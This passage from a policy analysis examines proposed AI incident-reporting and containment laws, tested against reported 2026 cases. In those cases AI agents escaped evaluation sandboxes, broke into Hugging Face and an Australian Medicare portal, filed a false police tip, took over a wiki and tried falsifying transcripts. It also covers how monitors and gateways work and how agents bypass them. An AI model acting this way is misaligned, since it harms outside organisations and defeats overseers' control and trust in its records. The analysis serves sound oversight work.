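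Even a well-aimed technical rule may not stay useful for long. Giving models internet access was standard in the UK institute's hacking tests when it tested Claude Mythos 5, but according to Anthropic, it no longer is. Anthropic has also changed its advice about instructions to the model, and now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. If a law had required that wording in the spring, testers would have had to use a sentence that probably made the incidents worse.

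A response time fixed in law could also set too low a standard. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs. A statute that copied OpenAI's 30-minute limit would already have been less demanding than Anthropic's practice, and companies might have treated the limit as sufficient.

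A duty to report is less likely to go out of date in this way. People will still understand "unauthorised access to another organisation's computer" when today's sandboxes are obsolete. The threshold that determines which companies must report may go out of date sooner, since it usually depends on computing power or revenue. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend giving policymakers a way to change the numbers or replace the measure.

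### What Anthropic gave up without a law

In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring can stop the kind of unintended actions it had found. Anthropic had already disconnected some of its riskiest hacking tests.

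Europa Press gives no figure for the research the suspension delayed. The suspension fairly clearly makes some of the agents' mistakes harder to find, because a website copied into a sandbox will not behave exactly like the live site, and some mistakes depend on the difference. Anthropic can still run many tests offline, so its evaluations have not stopped altogether.

The company said that it had earlier paused all its hacking evaluations. It stopped them on 23 July and had resumed them by 31 August, so the pause lasted 39 days at most. It also paused higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of the training had restarted by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls.

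No law required these pauses, so critics can't attribute all the delay from containment to regulation. A careful company would accept much of it anyway. If Congress had banned live internet access in internal evaluations on the day Anthropic suspended it, the ban would have added almost no delay at first. It would add delay later if Anthropic had good evidence that its new controls worked but had to wait for Congress to change the law.

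That wait could be long. SB 53's reporting threshold proved too narrow in July, and in mid-November the Governor was still announcing recommendations for changing it. An outdated containment rule could hold up useful experiments for at least as long. But companies can also restart too soon, as OpenAI did in early July. For containment, giving an agency the power to approve or delay restarts would therefore be better than a fixed ban in a statute, if the agency had enough expert staff to decide quickly.

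### The pathogen laws

The best-known attempt to measure how much security rules burden researchers comes from biology. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 restricted who could work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins the US government considers most dangerous, and regulated how laboratories secured them. In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues published a study of the laws' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

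Dias and colleagues compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after the laws. They counted the papers and their authors, traced which organisations worked together, and compared the number of papers with the research money awarded. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the laws did not cover.

They found what CMU Portugal, a partnership involving the researchers' university, describes as a roughly two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. Casman told The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that the average number of anthrax papers per $1 million of funding fell from 17 to 3. *Pathogen Security* gives the figures for all three organisms, from which it is easy to work out the cost per paper:

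| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| Unregulated control | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper also rose by half for the unregulated bacterium used as a control, so the laws probably did not cause the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. Dividing by the control's increase still leaves substantial rises, by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

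But these numbers can't show how much research the laws prevented. The numbers of papers and authors and the rate at which new authors joined all pointed to a growing field after 2002. The government had greatly increased biodefence spending, and much of that money could have gone to secure laboratories, vaccines and equipment, which produce few papers per dollar. The control would not correct for this if the new money went mainly to the regulated pathogens. A count of papers also doesn't measure how useful they were.

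The laws also combined several requirements: laboratories had to register, the government had to screen staff, and anyone who lost a pathogen had to report it. The study can't separate the burden of reporting from that of the other requirements, but screening and physical security were surely a heavier burden than the occasional report. The study is therefore better evidence about containment rules than about reporting rules.

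Overlapping rules may have added to the burden. The review *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* explains that laboratories were subject to health department regulations and separate oversight of genetic engineering. Government agencies that worked with select agents added stricter programmes. Frontier developers could face a similar burden if California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and Congress each required a different form or test environment. Shared definitions and a common form would reduce that burden without weakening any of the duties.

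### Small companies and outside testers

The technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI may already have the systems and money to absorb new security costs, but its competitors may not. This difference matters less for reporting. In the earlier estimate, the investigation and report together cost $258,000, which is about 0.05% of $500 million, the revenue at which SB 53's penalties begin. For a start-up with a budget of $5 million, the same work would cost about 5% of the budget. Few companies that small train frontier models, but some test other companies' models.

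Exempting these testers from containment rules would be risky. All four break-ins that Anthropic examined in September happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built. The effect on the organisations that Claude entered would have been the same whatever the partner's size.

Anthropic has in effect written its own rules for such partners. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and the tester should check this before every evaluation. Testers should also monitor the agent while it works. They should confirm that the task is possible, because agents given impossible tasks often look for other ways to succeed. A law with similar requirements could make the developer pay for them or supply the test environment. Large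 developers would then bear more of the cost, but testers would depend on them more.

### Gathering evidence first

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn about acting too early, but also that waiting risks leaving people exposed to serious harm. They call this an "evidence dilemma" and propose starting with laws that produce evidence, such as SB 53.

The need for more evidence is sometimes a convincing reason to delay detailed containment rules, but it is a poor reason to delay reporting rules, because incident reports provide part of that evidence. Lawmakers specifying how companies should isolate their agents need to know how agents have escaped, which controls failed and how often the same failure recurs.

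## Proposed reporting rules, tested on the 2026 cases

A law requiring frontier developers to report incidents would leave them nearly as free as they were in 2026 unless it also specified which events count, when the deadline starts, who receives the report, who investigates, what evidence the company must keep, and whether a court can use the report against the company. Legislators, researchers and OpenAI itself proposed answers during 2026, and the dates of that summer's incidents show fairly precisely what some of those proposals would have produced.

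### What a reporting rule has to settle

The most important part of a reporting rule is its trigger, the kind of event that must be reported. A harm-based trigger requires a report only when someone suffers a specified kind of injury or loss. Most of the triggers in California's SB 53 are harm-based. A boundary-crossing trigger requires a report when an agent acts on an outside organisation's system beyond the limits its operator set, even if it does no damage. A near-miss trigger adds events that could easily have led to such a crossing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025.

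Lawmakers must also decide whether internal tests count and who has to report them. Most of the 2026 cases happened in tests or training, so a law that excluded these would not cover the events that prompted it. Other cases could go unreported if only developers had to report, because an outside tester may hold the records, as the UK institute did, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may never see how people use it. Matias and Zhang therefore want the reporting duty to cover the whole supply chain.

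Hoefer uses the false murder tip in Philadelphia to show that one incident can involve at least three dates relevant to a reporting deadline. Claude submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A short deadline running from July would have passed before Anthropic knew of the tip. A deadline running from detection is fairer, but it doesn't limit how long a company with poor monitoring can take to notice an incident. It works well only if the law separately requires the company to monitor for incidents.

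Who receives a report affects how frank it will be. Wei and Heim compared nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, including some run by regulators and some by agencies without regulatory powers. A regulator can act on what it learns, so companies will choose their words carefully. An agency that only studies incidents may hear more, but it cannot hold anyone to account. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a mixed system, which could include citizen reporting by members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups. That would help a wiki editor who notices strange edits but does not know whose agent is making them.

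### Bills in Congress

The federal bill that deals most directly with models evading oversight is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June. A developer would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had happened. The Secretary would decide which models the law covers, giving particular weight to their capabilities.

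Reportable events would include the theft of a model's weights, the discovery of certain dangerous capabilities, and attempts by a model to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. These events would be reportable even if they harmed nobody.

Moran's bill exempts a model's behaviour during a test only if the test was designed to elicit that behaviour and was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. OpenAI could argue that its benchmark was designed to elicit break-ins, but it would struggle to show that the benchmark alone caused an attack on a real company, or that the attack does not indicate how the model would act in deployment.

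The bill's near-miss clause covers a serious event that was reasonably likely to happen and that only luck prevented. If an escaping agent failed because the server it was attacking happened to be offline, the developer might have to report the attempt. If the developer's own gateway stopped the agent, the clause would not apply. This distinction is sensible because only the first case reveals a missing safeguard. But the bill's main clause already covers a model that is merely "attempting" to evade oversight, so the developer might have to report the blocked attempt anyway.

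The Secretary could demand records, take testimony under oath and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. If OpenAI's report on the Medicare break-in had been due seven days after 12 August, and the company had sent it only when it emailed Services Australia on 10 September, the report would have been 22 days late. The maximum penalty would have been $44 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

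On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the broader *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill went from discussion draft to introduction in only seven weeks. It borrows SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident, but would count loss of control and unauthorised access to weights without the death or injury that SB 53 requires.

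The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred. A company could no longer wait for an investigation to produce a final classification, as OpenAI's witness in California seemed to want. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue over violations, so California's Rob Bonta would not have to depend on a victim's announcement to learn of an incident. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could say that one agent straying onto one website did not qualify.

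A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. It would also require incident reports, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

As of 30 November, when Fischer and Presta reviewed the law, none of this had created a clear federal duty to report breakouts. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

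### What GovAI and OpenAI asked for

GovAI's policy brief of 18 September, by Zaheed Kara, examines the gaps in state and EU rules and makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause in training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it possible to trace an agent more reliably.
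5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours that encourage candid, early reports.
7. Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation, to cover tests explicitly, would matter most in the EU, where the research exemption may apply to an unreleased model. In California, the obstacle was SB 53's harm threshold, so covering tests would have achieved little without a broader trigger for reporting.

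Being able to trace agents to their developer would have saved Hugging Face some time. It knew by 16 July that an AI agent system had broken in, but OpenAI did not admit until 20 July that it was probably responsible. A developer could, for example, send all its agents' traffic through a gateway that attaches the company's name to every request. An agent that bypassed the gateway would also bypass the labelling, so this would help least in the worst escapes.

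The Medicare case shows why the law should specify how long companies must keep records. A company that deleted transcripts after 30 days could have destroyed the evidence of the 19 June break-in on 19 July, possibly weeks before its security team looked for it. The records also need protection from the agents, some of which experimented with falsifying transcripts during the Hugging Face attack. Hoefer notes that the federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs.

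Unlike METR and Redwood, independent investigators with legal powers would not have to accept a company's terms. GovAI would reserve such investigations for sufficiently serious cases, which seems right because even a partial study of one incident took three outsiders six days.

On 21 August, OpenAI proposed that California extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Under this proposal, Constantin reports, developers would have to monitor for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins fit that wording, because agents took private code in one and non-public data in the other. The wording does not cover the false murder tip, the 20 incomplete visa applications that Claude filed between May and August, or the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over.

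The duty to monitor is the more useful half of the proposal, because slow detection caused most of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases.

### Independent verification

A reporting law also needs a way to find incidents that companies do not report. California's SB 813 approached this through private verifiers. The version State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 proposed that state-approved organisations certify AI models, and it offered developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

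The FRONTIER Act has a broadly similar scheme for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over the text before officials read it.

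Six months is too long to wait for news of a break-in, so verification cannot replace incident reports, though a verifier searching the logs might discover that a report was missing. But the company chooses its verifier and has an interest in choosing a lenient one. The bill's main safeguard against this is that the verifier can lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. SB 813's original offer of legal protection would have made a lenient certificate more harmful, because a victim might have found it harder to sue.

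### Australia's response

The Australian government said on 10 November that it accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare case. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour as well as hacking by agents, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story, treats mandatory reporting as settled policy, but the government has agreed only to consider it. Legislation is due in Parliament in 2027.

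Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that do not notify the government "rapidly". "Rapidly" is a standard rather than a fixed deadline, so OpenAI could have argued in September that it was acting as rapidly as a thorough investigation allowed. A deadline in hours, which "time-bound" seems to imply, would prevent that argument. "Misaligned behaviour" will also need a definition, or it could include every time a model ignores an instruction.

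Two other recommendations are hard to reconcile. The government will explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, but it will also consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. A company that expects prosecution will hesitate to report a near miss. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who wants criminal liability because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough".

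Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 already offers a partial answer. It created "limited use" protections for information that companies share with the government, as the consulting firm Protiviti (2025) explains. Broadly, officials can use the information to respond to an attack but not to build a case against the company that supplied it, though a regulator can still gather the same facts with its own powers. The Act also created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which could be a model for investigating serious AI incidents without deciding who is liable.

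Australia also has to fix how it receives reports. A reporting deadline would have done little in September if the report had still gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has reached a similar conclusion. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists mandatory incident reporting and enforceable containment among the gaps in Britain's rules.

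### How pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake, but their company had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

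A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake or sees a hazard sends a report to NASA, which has no power to discipline anyone. Analysts read it, may call the reporter with questions, and alert the FAA if the hazard is urgent. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name and returns it. It removes other identifying details from the report and can then add the report to a public database.

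If the FAA discovers the mistake in some other way, the pilot can use the date stamp to show that the report was sent within ten days. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the report was on time, the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or conduct that shows a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name.

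This system would not work well for AI companies. NASA can hide who sent a report because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but removing OpenAI's name from an account of 700 agents attacking Hugging Face would not have hidden which company was involved. The exclusions would also have removed the protection in the most serious cases. A break-in at another company looks more like an accident or a crime than a missed radio call, and a developer that carried on after several alerts might struggle to call the result inadvertent. Aviation can be lenient because a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents whether or not anyone volunteers a report.

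The aviation model fits individual employees much better. Under it, an engineer who had seen OpenAI's agents on the internet in May could have told a neutral agency without alleging that anyone had broken the law, an allegation that California's whistleblower rules often require. AI engineers have no federal licence that the government could agree not to suspend, so they would need protection against dismissal instead.

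### The 72-hour law for cyberattacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is closer to most AI reporting proposals. Congress passed it in March 2022 for organisations in sectors such as energy, healthcare and finance. An organisation must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. It must also keep the relevant data and report any important new information.

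CISA can request information from an organisation that fails to report an incident. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can go to court to enforce.

If a company reports an incident, nobody can use the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. Regulators generally cannot act against the company using information they obtained only through the report, and the public cannot get the report through a freedom of information request. But if CISA has to subpoena the information, it may pass what it obtains to regulators or prosecutors. This gives companies a reason to report before they are subpoenaed, and an AI law should include the same incentive.

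CIRCIA's history is less encouraging, because its reporting duty takes effect only when CISA issues final regulations. CISA proposed them in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes compliance checklists, describes both time limits as proposed. Even on the revised timetable, the first compulsory report would come more than four years after the law passed. Moran's bill would also need regulations to identify the models it covers, and it gives the Secretary 180 days to write them.

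The analogy with AI fails mainly because CIRCIA, like the data-breach laws, relies on the victim to report, and the victim of an escaped agent may not have noticed anything. Shielding the victim of a crime from lawsuits is also easier to justify than shielding the company whose software did the damage. Moran's bill nevertheless gives AI developers protections very similar to those in CIRCIA.

### Three cases and three triggers

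Suppose a law in force throughout 2026 had required companies to report to a national AI authority within 72 hours of reasonably believing that the reporting trigger had occurred. Companies would also have had to tell any outside organisation affected. The harm-based trigger requires death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

| | Harm-based trigger | Boundary-crossing trigger | Near-miss trigger |
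|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No report | By 23 July, to the authority and Hugging Face | By 30 June, or 8 July if OpenAI dismissed the first alert; to the authority |
| Medicare portal | No report | By 15 August, to the authority and Services Australia | By 15 August, to the same recipients, with the failed attempt on a second agency |
| Philadelphia tip | No report | Within three days of detection in late September, to the authority and the police | The same |
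| Likely number of reports | Almost none | Perhaps hundreds a year | Thousands, or far more |

The harm-based trigger covers none of the three cases. A lower damage threshold of, say, $1 million might cover the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI would then have needed to estimate another company's losses before it knew whether to report.

The boundary-crossing trigger makes a large difference only in the Medicare case, where Services Australia would have heard at least 26 days sooner. OpenAI told Hugging Face that it was probably responsible within a day of the alert that led to the discovery, which was faster than the law would have required. In Philadelphia, the police might have heard a few days earlier.

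A duty to report "unauthorised access" would not cover the false tip, because anybody may fill in the police form. A duty to report "acting on an outside system beyond the limits of the task" would cover it, but the company would have to judge what those limits were. A reasonable compromise would require companies to report any break-in within 72 hours and let them report less serious violations of the task's limits together once a month, provided that they told the affected organisation at once.

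The near-miss trigger is the only one that clearly could have produced a report before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reported the alert of 27 June within 72 hours, the authority would have had 11 days to ask why the evaluation was still running. The sightings of agents on the internet around 26 May might have led to an earlier report. The boundary-crossing trigger might also have covered those sightings, if merely reaching the internet counts as acting on an outside system.

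But OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the run continue, might well have decided that the event was not a near miss. A list of specific signs of a near miss would leave less to their judgement. It could include an agent reaching the internet from an environment meant to be offline, or gaining administrator control of a system outside its task. The list would clearly have covered the takeover of the internal software service, which responders found on 5 July.

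In the Medicare example, a report that OpenAI sent only to the US government would not by itself have helped Australian officials. The law should therefore require companies to notify the victim's government when the victim is a public agency abroad.

### Which trigger would flood the regulator

If five large developers each reported 100 boundary crossings a year, and an official needed two days to deal with each report, the 500 reports would take 1,000 working days. That is a year's work for about five full-time officials, which any serious regulator could manage.

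Near misses could be far more numerous. If one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's search flagged had contained a near miss, Anthropic alone would have sent 9,200 reports. Five such companies would have sent 46,000, and reading them at the same pace would take more than 400 people working for a year. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and Anthropic would search several years' work at most once, but the regulator would clearly need some kind of filter. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of Wei and Heim's paper, gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event. There is no strong reason to expect the same ratio for AI agents, which make many more attempts than people do.

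Moran's bill would have this problem because its clause on evading oversight has no severity threshold. A model's attempt to deceive its operator about a trivial coding error would arguably qualify, and a cautious company would report every such case to avoid a daily fine.

NASA handles roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year partly by screening them all and analysing only some in depth. An AI authority could do the same, but it would be cheaper to have companies do part of the sorting. Companies could file a separate report for each near miss in which only luck prevented harm. They could send a quarterly count of the near misses that their safeguards stopped, along with the number of tests they ran. The authority could then inspect a random sample of the counted near misses to check whether a company was including embarrassing events that should have been reported separately.

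### Reports as evidence

Hoefer observes that a candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff or prosecutor needs the same facts. Companies will report as little as they can if the law offers no protection, but too much protection could let a developer report a damaging incident so that nobody can use it against the company.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends a safe harbour for companies against liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system, and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A company would still be liable for what its agent did.

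Moran's bill makes roughly the same distinction. Courts could not admit the report, or material that the company created solely to prepare it, in a civil or criminal case against that company. Governments could not use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still act on it to prevent a risk to public safety, and anyone could sue or prosecute using facts obtained independently.

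The word "independently" will cause disputes over evidence. Suppose OpenAI reports that its staff saw an alert on 27 June, and California's Attorney General then demands the staff's messages from that day. OpenAI could argue that he knew what to ask for only because of the report. If a court agreed, an early report could prevent the state from obtaining the most important evidence. The law should state that logs, alerts and messages that existed before the report remain available to courts and regulators, even if the report led them to ask. This would stop companies from using a report to shield existing records, without giving them a reason to fear reporting.

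If the law protects only material that a company creates "solely" for the report, a court may admit a root-cause analysis that the company also needs to fix its sandbox. Lawyers may then again tell investigators not to write the analysis down. Congress could extend the protection to one formal analysis per incident if the company gives the authority a complete copy.

The protection should depend on a prompt and honest report, as it does for pilots and, in part, under CIRCIA. Under a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI could have qualified for protection over the Hugging Face attack but not over the Medicare break-in, which it first reported almost four weeks too late. Individual engineers need stronger protection than their employer because they may face dismissal or prosecution for a decision they shared with others. The same approach would let Australia have both its protected reports and its new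 offence, since prosecutors could use a company's ordinary records to prove that it failed to take reasonable steps.

This protection should not cover the notice to the victim. Services Australia needed to know when the agent had entered, which files it had read and what it had left on the server. OpenAI could have provided this in one page without saying who was at fault, and Services Australia should have been free to use that page in court.
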